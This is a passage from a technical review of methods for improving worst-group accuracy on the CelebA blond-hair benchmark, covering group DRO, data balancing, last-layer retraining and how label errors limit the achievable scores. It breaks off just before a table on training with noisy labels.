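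Theory for simpler models supports this. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, long training without a regularization penalty leads it to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, so reweighting the examples does not move it. Deep networks need not behave exactly like this. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst group against 60.0% for standard training, although both had fitted all the training images.

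### What regularisation changes

Regularisation means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. The first was a stronger weight penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 to make the peculiarities of single photographs harder to memorise. The second was early stopping, where they ended training after one epoch, before the network had time to memorise much.

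| Settings | Method | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, 50 epochs | Standard | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| | Group DRO | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | Standard | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| | Group DRO | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | Standard | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| | Group DRO | 91.8% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

(After one epoch the training figures are lower than the test figures, probably because the program recorded them while the network was still learning.)

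A regularised network cannot fit every training image, and the objective determines which errors it makes. In standard training, errors on blond men add little to the total loss because the group is so small. Group DRO gives these errors more weight. The strong penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so the better fit to blond men in training carried over to new images of them. With the strong penalty, group DRO classified 88 more of the 180 test images of blond men correctly than standard training did, if blond men were the worst group for both methods, but its average accuracy was lower, with about 460 more errors across the whole test set.

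The standard network with the strong penalty classified only 40.4% of its worst group correctly in training, so it had not memorised the blond men, yet it still failed on new ones. Memorisation therefore cannot fully explain the failure. In the unregularised network, memorisation hid the problem on the training images and left group DRO no loss to reduce. Bayat and colleagues argue that spurious correlations do harm in combination with memorisation, but in their example the core feature is enough to separate the classes and training continues until every example fits. A penalised or briefly trained network on CelebA never fits every example.

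Idrissi and colleagues later confirmed that group DRO depends on regularisation. Its worst-group accuracy peaked early in training and then declined. When they allowed neither early stopping nor strong penalties, it fell by 10.3 points on average over four datasets. Early stopping can be enough without a strong penalty, since their best group DRO model on CelebA used the usual penalty of 0.0001 and stopped after about 15 of 60 epochs. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* instead changes the loss so that a model can trade accuracy between groups even when it fits all its training data.

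It is less clear what the regularised network has learned. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, regularisation forces it to rely on "actually causal concepts". The accuracies would also fit a network that detects the same features as before but combines them differently. An ideal classifier needs far stronger evidence from the hair to call a man blond than to call a woman blond, with thresholds of 48 for men and 3.1 for women. Class imbalance alone would set both thresholds at 5.7, and the correlation with gender moves them apart. Weighting all four groups equally lowers both to 1. Group DRO therefore counteracts both the imbalance and the correlation, so its lead over standard training, like the statistic *K*, does not isolate the effect of gender.

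### Group size and fixed weights

Even with regularisation, small groups tend to lose more accuracy between training and test than large ones. In the Waterbirds network with a strong penalty, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

adjusted loss of group *g* = average loss of *g* + *C* / √*n*_g

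They tried whole numbers from 0 to 5 for the constant *C*. With *C* = 5, the allowance is 0.134 for blond men and 0.019 for non-blond women. The allowance does not depend on the network, so it affects training only through the group weights. The algorithm keeps increasing the weight on blond men relative to non-blond women until the training loss for blond men is about 0.12 lower. In standard training the allowance would have no effect, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

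The adjustment raised the worst-group score on CelebA from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference of two photographs of blond men. On Waterbirds, it raised the score from 84.6% to 90.5%. The benefit on CelebA was probably small because the strong penalty had already made the gap between training and test performance similar across the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the same 1/√*n*_g scaling, but to allow for larger changes within small groups.

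Upweighting is a simpler way to improve accuracy on blond men. It draws training images from each group with equal probability, which fixes the four group weights at a quarter each. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with standard training and group DRO after a wider search for the penalty and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Method | Average, test | Worst group, test |
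|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Upweighting | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the groups equal weight. Adapting the weights during training added 5.6 points, or ten photographs, and some of that may be sampling error. The adaptive weights mattered much more in the sentence-pair task, where group DRO scored 77.7% on the worst group and upweighting scored 64.8%, slightly below standard training. Upweighting seems to have overemphasised a rare group in that task at the expense of the others.

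In principle, well-chosen fixed weights can do as well as group DRO if the loss is convex. For other losses this can fail, as the paper illustrates with an invented example that has two data points and one adjustable number. The best compromise has a loss of 0.6 on the worse point, but any fixed weighting gives a loss of 1.0 on one of the points.

These results date from 2019, and later tuning raised the baseline. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from standard training and 86.9% from group DRO, which reduces group DRO's lead from 41 points to about 7. Group DRO's score has been fairly stable, and Bayat and colleagues list it at 88.3%.

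### Groups that leave out gender

All these group DRO runs used the Male label, which also defines the test groups. In practice, researchers may not know which attribute is spuriously correlated with the label. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the strong penalty, but replaced Male with Wearing_Lipstick and added Eyeglasses, Smiling, Double_Chin and Oval_Face as distractors. Five attributes and the hair label, each with two values, give 2⁶ = 64 groups.

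The network scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the Male label and 37.8% for standard training. This is a good result given how poorly the new groups match the old ones. Blond men without lipstick now share their groups with blond women without lipstick, and the four distractors divide them among 16 groups. The training set has only 1,387 blond men, an average of 87 per group, so some of the group losses must have been very noisy.

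The experiment changed two things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the 7.8-point drop came from using lipstick and how much from the distractors. Lipstick is also closely linked to gender in these photographs, and an attribute with a weaker link might have helped less. We also do not know which feature the standard network had used. Training against a link between lipstick and blond hair helped blond men, but it could have done so whether the network had relied on make-up, the shape of the face, or several such cues together.

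## Data balancing and methods that need fewer gender labels

Idrissi and colleagues tested how much of group DRO's advantage remains when simpler methods are tuned just as carefully. They compared seven methods, four of which only balance the training data. For each method, they drew 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, weight penalty and batch size. They trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA five times with each combination, for 60 epochs each time, and picked the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

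Balancing can mean subsampling or reweighting. Subsampling discards images once, before training starts, until all classes or all groups are the same size. Reweighting, like the upweighting that Sagawa and colleagues tried, keeps every image but draws images from the smaller classes or groups more often.

| Method | Gender labels in training | Worst-group accuracy (± standard deviation over five runs) |
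|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7 ± 3.7 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 ± 7.7 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 ± 3.3 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 ± 2.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1 |

Group subsampling keeps 1,387 images from each group, 5,548 in total, and discards the other 97% of the training set. It still came within 1.3 points of group DRO, a difference of about two photographs of blond men. The three methods that train with gender labels did not differ significantly on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods fail to make good use of all the data. But the score depends mainly on blond men, and group subsampling keeps all of them, discarding only images from groups that a network already classifies well.

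Subsampling also depends less on regularisation than reweighting does. Without early stopping or strong penalties, group subsampling lost 1.5 points on average over four datasets, while group reweighting lost 12. Reweighting cannot move the widest-margin boundary of a linear classifier, but discarding examples can if it removes some of those nearest the boundary.

### How standard training reached 80%

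Standard training scored 79.7%, against 41% to 48% in earlier papers, and several combinations of settings gave similar results. The five best scored between 75.4% and 80.8% on the test set, and all used a weight penalty of 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.0001 or 0.001. The best one stopped after about 40 epochs.

A strong penalty is not enough by itself, since Sagawa and colleagues got only 37.8% from standard training with the same penalty. Its effect depends on the learning rate, because each update in this type of training shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the penalty. Idrissi and colleagues found that the methods were most sensitive to the learning rate, but they did not vary the settings one at a time, so it is not certain which setting made the difference.

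Gender labels also helped standard training. It ignores them when it updates the network, but Idrissi and colleagues used them to choose among 50 combinations of settings and 60 epochs. When they chose by average accuracy instead, standard training lost 15.6 points on average over the four datasets.

The higher baseline weakens the case for newer methods. *Just Train Twice* reported 81.1% for its own method, 34 points above standard training. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, the same method scored four points below standard training, though the difference was not significant.

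### What class balance alone achieves

Class reweighting draws blond and non-blond images equally often. It does not account for gender, so about 94% of the blond images in a batch still show women. Blond men rise from 0.9% to 2.9% of all images drawn. For an ideal classifier, the strength of hair evidence needed to answer "blond" falls from 48 to 8.4 for men and from 3.1 to 0.55 for women. The threshold for men is still about 15 times the threshold for women.

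This change raised worst-group accuracy by 3.2 points, closing part of the 7.2-point gap between standard training and group DRO. With only five runs per method, the gain could be due to chance. Class subsampling gained 0.2 points, perhaps because it discards 70% of the training images. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it may accidentally drop most of the worst group, but on CelebA it keeps every image in that group, because the group is blond and blond is the smaller class.

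Balancing the classes does not guarantee a good score either. *HSFM* starts from a network trained on a class-balanced version of CelebA, with settings chosen without gender labels. This network scored 30.6% on the worst group.

Even so, the gain from class reweighting shows a weakness in the benchmark. A network that labels more people of both genders as blond will classify more blond men correctly. A higher worst-group score is therefore not enough to show that a network relies less on gender.

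### Upweighting the mistakes of a first network

Labelling an attribute for every training image can be expensive, and researchers have looked for substitutes. *Just Train Twice* uses a network's own mistakes:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early, before it can memorise the exceptions.
2. List the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on a dataset that contains each listed image many times and every other image once.

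The first network should make most of its mistakes on images that go against the correlation. On CelebA, the list of its mistakes contained 94.7% of the blond men in the training set, but they made up only 9.4% of the list. These figures imply a list of about 14,000 images. According to the paper's breakdown, about three quarters of them show blond women, nearly half of all those in the training set. A blond man is therefore about twice as likely as a blond woman to be on the list, but about 86% of the list is blond. On CelebA, the method thus acts largely as class balancing, with some extra weight for blond men.

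It also lowered average accuracy substantially, from 95.6% to 88.0%. It classified 61 more blond men in the test set correctly but made roughly 1,500 more errors overall.

The mix of groups on the list seems to matter more than which images are on it. On Waterbirds, the researchers replaced each listed image with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. It fell much further, to between 72% and 77%, when they updated the list every 10 or 20 epochs.

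This may explain the weaker results of CVaR DRO, an earlier method that trains on the images that currently have the highest losses. Its best setting on CelebA used the 0.852% of images with the highest losses, which matches the share of blond men in the training set. But those images included only 13% of the blond men, and the method scored 64.4%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Most of the layers in a ResNet-50 turn a photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects only this last layer:

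1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Freeze all the layers that produce the features.
3. Take the same number of images from each group in a set that the network did not train on.
4. Fit a new last layer to those images.

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) lists DFR's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 88.3%, about the same as group DRO. DFR needs gender labels only for the images in step 3, which usually come from the validation set. That set has 182 blond men, so a sample balanced across the four groups can contain at most 728 images. The version of DFR in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* draws ten such samples and averages the resulting last layers.

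DFR's success suggests that a network can learn what blond hair looks like on men even with standard training. DFR takes its features from a network trained in the standard way, and a few hundred balanced images are enough to find a combination of those features that correctly classifies nearly nine in ten blond men. The original network seems to fail mostly because of how its last layer weights the features. As with group DRO, the improvement does not separate the effect of gender from that of class imbalance.

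Qiu and colleagues developed automatic feature reweighting (AFR) to retrain the last layer without gender labels. They train a network on 80% of the training images and run it on the other 20%. For each of these held-out images, they record the probability *p* that the network gives to the correct label, and set the image's weight in proportion to

exp(−γ*p*) / (number of held-out images with the same hair label)

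The constant γ controls how much extra weight the badly classified images get. If γ is 4, an image of a blond person that the network gives a 10% probability of being blond counts 30 times as much as one it gives 95%. It counts about 170 times as much as a non-blond image that the network gives a 95% probability of being non-blond. The method then retrains the last layer with these weights, plus a penalty that keeps the layer close to the original. This adds about 6% to the training time, while *Just Train Twice* takes about three times as long as standard training.

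AFR scored 82.0% on CelebA. Qiu and colleagues traced its difficulties to blond women, who are the second-worst group and far more numerous than blond men. A low γ gives blond men too little weight, while a high γ gives most of the extra weight to blond women and lowers accuracy in one of the non-blond groups. When Qiu and colleagues used the gender labels to weight all four groups equally, retraining the last layer on the same images reached 86%.

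They then tested whether a better formula could close this gap. They trained a small neural network to find the weights that would best balance the groups, using only the first network's predictions and the hair labels, but it could not balance them either. Those inputs are much the same for a blond woman and a blond man whom the first network misses. This limit would also apply to *Just Train Twice*, which reweights images using only predictions and hair labels.

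On CelebA, AFR's score stayed almost constant as γ changed, which supports the point about class balance. At γ = 0 the weights depend only on the hair label, so if the score is similar there too, class balance accounts for nearly all of the method's gain.

Correct-N-Contrast, which Qiu and colleagues list at 88.8%, avoids the limit by changing the features as well. It trains a second network to produce similar features for images that have the same hair label but got different predictions from the first network. The second network also learns to produce different features for images that have different hair labels but got the same prediction. The method needs no gender labels in training, but it takes about six times as long as standard training.

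### Estimating the gender labels

Another option is to guess the missing labels and then use group DRO. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, trained a gender classifier on a small set of labelled images and used it to estimate, for every training image, the probability that it shows a man. Their version of group DRO divides each image between two groups accordingly. If a blond person is a man with a probability of 80%, the image counts as 0.8 of an image in the group of blond men and 0.2 of an image in the group of blond women. The loss of group *g* is then a weighted average,

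(sum of *q*_i × loss_i) / (sum of *q*_i)

where *q*_i is the probability that image *i* belongs to the group.

With 988 labelled images, about 5% of the validation set, the method scored 89.4%. Ghosal and Li's own run of group DRO scored 88.7% with gender labels for all 182,637 training and validation images. The difference amounts to about one photograph of a blond man, so the two methods are practically equal. Keeping the probabilities seems to help slightly, since the score was 87.5% when Ghosal and Li instead assigned each image to its more likely group.

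So few labels are enough because the gender classifier only has to recognise men, not blond men in particular. A random sample of 988 validation images would include about 420 men, of whom about nine would be blond. Ghosal and Li also tried a zero-shot classifier, which sorts images into categories without having trained on labelled examples of them. Group DRO scored 88.8% with the gender estimates from this classifier.

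Gender labels for individual images are therefore easy to replace on CelebA, but the method still requires knowing that gender is the attribute to balance. Researchers working with an unfamiliar dataset may not know which attribute matters. *Just Train Twice* and AFR do not require this information during training.

### Choosing settings without gender labels

Nearly all of these methods still use gender labels to choose their settings. *Just Train Twice*, AFR, the method of Ghosal and Li, and *HSFM* all select the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. *Just Train Twice* compared this with choosing by average accuracy for three methods that train without gender labels. One of them, Learning from Failure, trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to images that are hard for the biased network.

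| Method | Worst-group accuracy, settings chosen with gender labels | Worst-group accuracy, settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without the labels, all three methods scored below the 47.2% that standard training reached with the labels. The researchers found that choosing settings by average accuracy tends to favour weaker weight penalties and longer training, which make it easier for a network to memorise the exceptions.

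Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points across their seven methods, averaged over four datasets. Even Group DRO, which trains with group labels, fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, well below the 73.5% that standard training reached with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. On these datasets, group labels helped more in choosing settings than in training. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because anyone with labelled training images could set some aside for validation. Still, training without gender labels may only slightly reduce the need for them if the method uses them afterwards to choose settings.

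The number of labels available also affects which method is best. Qiu and colleagues gave AFR and DFR the same small fraction of the labelled validation set. AFR used these labels only to choose settings, while DFR used them to fit the last layer. AFR did much better on three of four datasets. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR as the number of labels grew.

Hair labels can partly make up for missing gender labels, as Yang and colleagues found when they chose models by accuracy on the worse of the two hair classes. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, from September 2026, uses no gender labels at any stage and similarly chooses the weight penalty by the average of the accuracies on the two hair classes.

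The paper addresses a bias in the last layer itself, where a penalty on large weights favors features that vary a lot between images because a small weight on them is enough to change the score. If one feature has 100 times the variance of another, using it to produce the same effect on the score adds only a hundredth as much to the penalty. Whitening removes this advantage by recombining and rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. The researchers then fit a class-balanced last layer.

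On CelebA, whitening significantly raised worst-group accuracy over ten trained networks, but adding it to DFR or AFR made no significant difference. The method also assumes that misleading features vary more than useful ones, which will not hold for every dataset.

### Where scores stand in 2026

*HSFM* (2026) also retrains only the last layer, but it alters the training features first. It starts with the features of 1,024 blond and 1,024 non-blond training images, and then repeats these steps:

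1. Find the 256 validation images in each hair class with the highest losses.
2. Train the last layer for ten steps on the stored features, and measure its loss on the hard validation images.
3. Calculate how that loss would change with each stored feature, and shift the features in the direction that lowers it.
4. After several rounds of such shifts, train the last layer on the altered features.

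The method scored 89.2% on CelebA with a ResNet-50. It does not use gender labels to alter the features, but the hard validation images probably contain many blond men. If the starting network misclassifies as many blond men in validation as in the test, about 126 of the 256 hardest blond images could show men. That would be about half, compared with 6% of all blond validation images.

Applying *HSFM* to features from CLIP, a large vision-language model, also raised worst-group accuracy, from 50.0% to 81.0%. This test used a resampled version of CelebA with a stronger correlation and only 100 test images per group, so the figures are not comparable with the standard scores. They do show that a last layer using features from a large pretrained model can still misclassify half of the images in a group.

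Zhao and colleagues avoid manual gender labels by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to break each face into separate concepts. They use a simple classifier to find the concepts that most strongly predict the hair label, and they treat those as the spurious attribute. Replacing such a concept with one from another image usually changed the gender of the generated face. They then use the resulting labels to train a large pretrained image network with group DRO, updating only a small number of added parameters.

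In a simplified version of the method, these labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 89.8% for real gender labels and 68.5% for random ones. The full method, which adds more automatically generated labels, reached 91.8%. Like the others, it uses real gender labels on the validation set to choose the final version.

Zhao and colleagues also collected CelebA scores from earlier papers. The table shows the best score they list for each publication year, and their own result for 2026.

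| Year | Best with gender labels in training | Best without |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 88.3% | – |
| 2021 | – | 81.1% |
| 2022 | – | 90.0% |
| 2023 | 91.0% | 86.5% |
| 2024 | 92.0% | 89.5% |
| 2025 | 91.4% | 91.1% |
| 2026 | – | 91.8% |

Progress has mostly levelled off. The best score among methods that use gender labels in training rose by 3.7 points between 2020 and 2024, which is about seven more photographs of blond men classified correctly, and no later method in the table has beaten the 2024 score. The best score without gender labels in training rose by 8.9 points between 2021 and 2022, but has risen by only 1.8 points since. The best scores of the two kinds of method now differ by 0.2 points, which is less than one photograph.

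Some of the remaining gains may come from better networks. Zhao and colleagues' pretrained network scored 67.4% with standard training, about 20 points more than the ResNet-50 in *Just Train Twice*. Methods that use a ResNet-50 have improved by only 0.3 points since 2019, from the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO to the 89.2% that *HSFM* reports.

Balancing the groups further is unlikely to help much. *HSFM* has an average accuracy of 90.6%, only 1.4 points above its worst-group accuracy, so it could gain little by giving up accuracy on the large groups to improve the worst one. A much higher score would require a network that more often matches the CelebA annotators' judgments of which hair is blond.

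## Errors and disagreement in the attribute labels

How much higher CelebA scores could go depends partly on how well people agree about which hair is blond. In an audit by Wu and colleagues, which appeared at a computer vision workshop in 2023, two annotators independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen images for all 40 attributes, using cropped pictures that may cut off some of the hair. They disagreed about blond hair on 101 of the images.

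Most of the 89.9% agreement probably concerns people who are clearly not blond. If each annotator marked about 150 images as blond, in line with CelebA's own share, then they agreed on about 100 of those, and about a third of the images that one annotator marked as blond were not marked as blond by the other.

### How consistent the hair labels are

Annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They agreed most on eyeglasses, with three disagreements, all about glasses pushed up on the head. On high cheekbones they disagreed 512 times, so their agreement was no better than chance. Agreement on blond hair falls between these two, while brown and black hair are among the less consistent attributes.

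Wu and colleagues then checked the labels that come with CelebA. The dataset contains copies of the same photograph, because websites often reuse pictures with a different brightness or other edits. A face-recognition program proposed likely pairs, and the researchers inspected them by eye and kept 5,068. The Blond_Hair labels differed in 112 pairs, or 2.2%. The 5,068 pairs contain 1,606 images marked blond, and 112 of those images, or 7%, have a copy marked not blond.

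Two labels for a rare attribute will often match by chance, because both are usually "no". The researchers therefore divided the number of differing pairs by the number they would expect if someone had assigned the labels at random, at the same overall rate. For blond hair, which 15.8% of these images have, this gives

112 / (2 × 0.158 × 0.842 × 5,068) ≈ 0.083

A score of 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means random labels.

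| Label | Disagreements between annotators (1,000 images) | Differing copies (5,068 pairs) | Inconsistency score for copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 |
| Brown hair | 284 | 376 | 0.226 |
| Black hair | 232 | 270 | 0.144 |
| Grey hair | 37 | 49 | 0.096 |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 0.084 |

The same calculation for the two annotators gives about 0.40 for blond hair if each marked 15% of the images, nearly five times the score for the copies. The copies may differ less because one person at the labelling company handled both copies of a picture, or because the company's annotators shared a rule for "blond" that the two new annotators lacked. Either way, comparing copies would reveal occasional slips but miss any mistake an annotator makes every time. If the slips are random and independent, an error rate of 1.1% per label would produce the 2.2% of differing pairs.

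### Why blond is a matter of degree

Hair colour varies continuously from nearly white to black, so a yes-or-no label for blond hair needs a cut-off somewhere between dark blond and light brown. Two careful people can choose different cut-offs and then disagree about any hair colour that falls between the two. A written definition with example pictures would reduce this disagreement.

Lighting also makes hair colour hard to judge. Flash or sunlight makes brown hair look lighter, and a dim room makes blond hair look darker. Warm light can make grey or white hair look yellowish, so an older man with short white hair may look blond. If dyed hair has dark roots, or brown hair has blond streaks, annotators have to decide whether it counts as blond. They also have to decide whether the label describes the hair in the picture or the person's usual colour.

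Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, measured how often CelebA's labels vary between photographs of the same person, on a scale from 0 (every photograph has the same label) to 100 (half have each label). Blond hair scored 13.5, which means that 6.8% of the average person's photographs carry the less common label. Liu and Guo treat such variation as a sign of wrong labels. This is reasonable for the shape of a nose, but celebrities often change their hair, and some of these people had dyed theirs, so variation in the blond label is harder to interpret.

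### Audits of wrong labels

Disagreement between two annotators does not show which one is right. To estimate error rates, Wu and colleagues had two people examine at least 500 images with each value of an attribute and reconsider the cases on which they differed until they agreed. They did this only for the 12 attributes with at least 95% agreement, which excluded Blond_Hair. If people cannot apply a label consistently, its estimated error rate would depend heavily on who did the checking.

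The errors were often lopsided. Of the people marked bald, 43% were not bald according to the audit, while only 0.4% of those marked not bald were. For grey hair the corresponding rates were 17% and 3.8%. The mouth-open label had the opposite pattern: 20.9% of the images marked closed showed an open mouth, and 1.6% of those marked open showed a closed one. (The paper's abstract assigns these two rates the other way round. The results table is probably right, because correcting the labels raised the share of open mouths from 48% to 63%.)

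In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) compared the labels of three face datasets, including CelebA, with human judgments. For each CelebA attribute, three evaluators labelled 50 random images marked with the attribute and 50 marked without it. Their judgments matched CelebA's labels in 94% of cases for Blond_Hair, compared with 90% for brown hair and 85% over all attributes. Precision and recall for Blond_Hair were also 94%, which means that three of the 50 images marked blond did not show blond hair and three of the 50 marked non-blond did.

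Three errors in 50 are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Still, the errors among non-blond images matter more than the even split suggests, because CelebA has nearly six times as many non-blond images as blond ones. If 6% of its 172,616 non-blond images showed blond people, about 10,400 images would be missing from the blond class, which has 29,983. Only about 73% of the images of blond people would then be labeled blond, compared with the 94% recall in a sample with equal numbers from each class.

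In *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, Lingenfelter and colleagues (2022) estimate that a third or more of the images contain at least one labeling error. They argue that classifiers struggle with many of the attributes because the labels are poor, not because the attributes are hard to predict, and they doubt that CelebA is suitable as a general benchmark for classification with imbalanced classes. However, each image has 40 labels, so if every label had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33% of the images would contain at least one error. The estimate is therefore compatible with either a fairly accurate blond label or a poor one.

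Automated methods find possible errors by comparing labels with a trained classifier's predictions. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2023) used one to estimate that more than 30,000 CelebA images, about 15%, have a wrong label. In an earlier paper, *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*, Speth and Hand developed a different method and tested it by adding errors to the labels. A standard classifier fails to identify about half of blond men as blond, so a method that relies on its predictions could report their correct labels as mistakes.

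### If 1% of non-blond men were marked blond

Even when the error rate is low, a large share of the labels in a small group can be wrong. The test set has 7,535 men labeled non-blond and 180 labeled blond. If annotators had mistakenly labeled 1% of the non-blond men as blond, about 75 of those 180 images, or 42%, would be wrongly labeled. At the same error rate among women, about 98 of the 2,480 women labeled blond, or 4%, would be wrongly labeled. In the training set, about 670 of the 1,387 men labeled blond would not be blond at the same rate.

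A classifier that judged everyone's hair correctly would then score 58% on blond men (105 of 180), while getting almost every other image right. Readers would probably conclude from those scores that it used gender as a shortcut. Classifiers given standard training scored between 41% and 48% on blond men in several papers, so wrong labels on this scale could account for much of their error on this group.

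Labelling some blond men as non-blond would hardly affect the worst-group score of a classifier that identified hair colour perfectly. If 1% of the men marked non-blond had blond hair, the classifier would lose one point on non-blond men and nothing on blond men. The errors would do their harm in training, where about 670 blond men would be labelled "not blond", compared with 1,387 labelled correctly. A network could lower its average loss on those labels by requiring stronger evidence before classifying a man as blond.

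### What scores near 90% rule out

Group DRO and several later methods score around 90% on the same 180 images, which limits how many of the labels can be random mistakes. Let *r* be the share of these images that do not show blond hair. If a model answers "blond" for a share *a* of the truly blond men and a share *b* of the wrongly marked ones, its score is

(1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

Men labelled blond through an annotator's random slip would look like other non-blond men. A model with about 90% accuracy in every group calls about one in ten non-blond men blond, so *b*, the share of these mislabelled men it calls blond, would be about 0.1. Even if the model recognises every truly blond man (*a* = 1), it can reach 90% accuracy on men labelled blond only if *r*, the mislabelled share of that group, is at most 0.11. That is 20 images, equal to about 0.26% of the non-blond men in the test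 set.

Random slips of this kind therefore cannot explain most of standard training's failure. The limit is well below the 1.1% slip rate suggested by the copied photographs, but both figures can be right because slips may be more common among women, who more often have hair between brown and blond. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Terhörst and colleagues report blond-hair results separately for men and women.

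Systematic mistakes are harder to rule out. In the hypothetical case with 75 wrong labels, a model that recognised every truly blond man would still need *b* to be at least 0.76 to score 90%, which means calling about three quarters of the wrongly labelled men blond. That could happen if the annotators' mistakes followed a pattern that a network can detect.

### When a network learns the annotators' habits

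Wu and colleagues used the mouth-open label to show that networks can learn such patterns. They corrected the labels, trained four kinds of network on the original and corrected versions, and tested each network on both.

| Labels used for training | Labels used for testing | Accuracy of the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 94.0–94.2% |
| Original | Corrected | 85.2–86.0% |
| Corrected | Original | 85.3–86.1% |
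| Corrected | Corrected | 95.2–95.5% |

According to the audited error rates, only about 88% of the original labels are right. A network that judged every mouth correctly would therefore match only that share of them. The networks trained on the original labels matched 94%, so they must have reproduced many of the mistakes. Their high accuracy partly reflected how well they had learned the annotators' habits. It fell by eight or nine points when the researchers corrected the test labels.

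A labelling habit among annotators can raise a model's test score only if it leaves a visible pattern and affects both the training and the test labels. CelebA probably meets the second condition, because one company labelled the whole dataset. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the company's annotators as paid adult participants, which leaves open how many there were and how they divided the work. If they tended to mark light brown hair as blond in sunny pictures, for example, a network could learn to do the same, and it would then score higher on CelebA but describe hair less accurately.

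The evidence for blond hair is less direct. Standard networks match CelebA's blond labels on about 95% of test images, while the two annotators recruited by Wu and colleagues matched each other on only 90%. The networks had an advantage because they were trained on 162,770 images labeled by the company's annotators. They probably learned a partly reasonable definition of blond hair, but may also have learned judgments peculiar to those annotators.

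Annotators may also have used a different cut-off for men than for women, for example by requiring lighter hair before calling a man blond. Gender would then be part of the labelling rule. A network that applied the same stricter standard to men would match the labels better, and would be accurately reproducing the annotators' judgment. Testing this would require people to compare hair colour with the faces hidden.

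### Noise as a ceiling on accuracy

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came across the label problem while testing a theory of shortcut learning in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. The theory concerns tasks in which one feature fully determines the label, as hair colour should in CelebA. Standard training can still favour a shortcut in these tasks because the loss keeps falling as the score for the correct answer rises. Their method, σ-damp, uses a loss that stops falling once that score is high enough and then rises again. This encourages similar scores for all images of a class, which is hard to achieve with a shortcut that works for only some of them.

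The method reached perfect accuracy on an artificial problem but not on CelebA. To find out why, Puli and colleagues removed the correlation between hair color and gender by reducing all four groups to the same size, then trained a network on this balanced data with σ-damp. They give the size as 5,000 samples, presumably the total, since the training set has only 1,387 blond men. The network scored 89% on its worst group. Many of the images it misclassified showed people with blond hair whom CelebA marks as non-blond, and the researchers concluded that label noise prevents perfect accuracy.

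Their conclusion is plausible, and 89% is close to what the best methods achieve on the full dataset. But a network trained on about 1,250 images per group may also make mistakes because it has seen too few examples. The researchers looked only at misclassified images, where wrong labels are more common, so we cannot use their 56 examples to estimate the overall error rate of the labels.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which group they fall in. Puli and colleagues point to a blond man marked non-blond and a non-blond woman marked blond. The benchmark counts them as a non-blond man and a blond woman, so neither mistake lowers the score on blond men. The highest score that a network judging hair correctly could get on blond men depends on how many of the 180 men marked blond have some other hair colour. Errors in the non-blond groups matter when a method has brought all the groups'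 scores close together, since one of those groups may then have the lowest score. If 6% of the non-blond labels were wrong at random, as the small sample in *MAAD-Face* suggests, a network that judged hair correctly could score no more than 94% on those groups.

### How label noise affects training

Researchers have also added label errors on purpose to see which training methods tolerate them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, from October 2026, flips each training label with a fixed probability and leaves the validation and test labels unchanged. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

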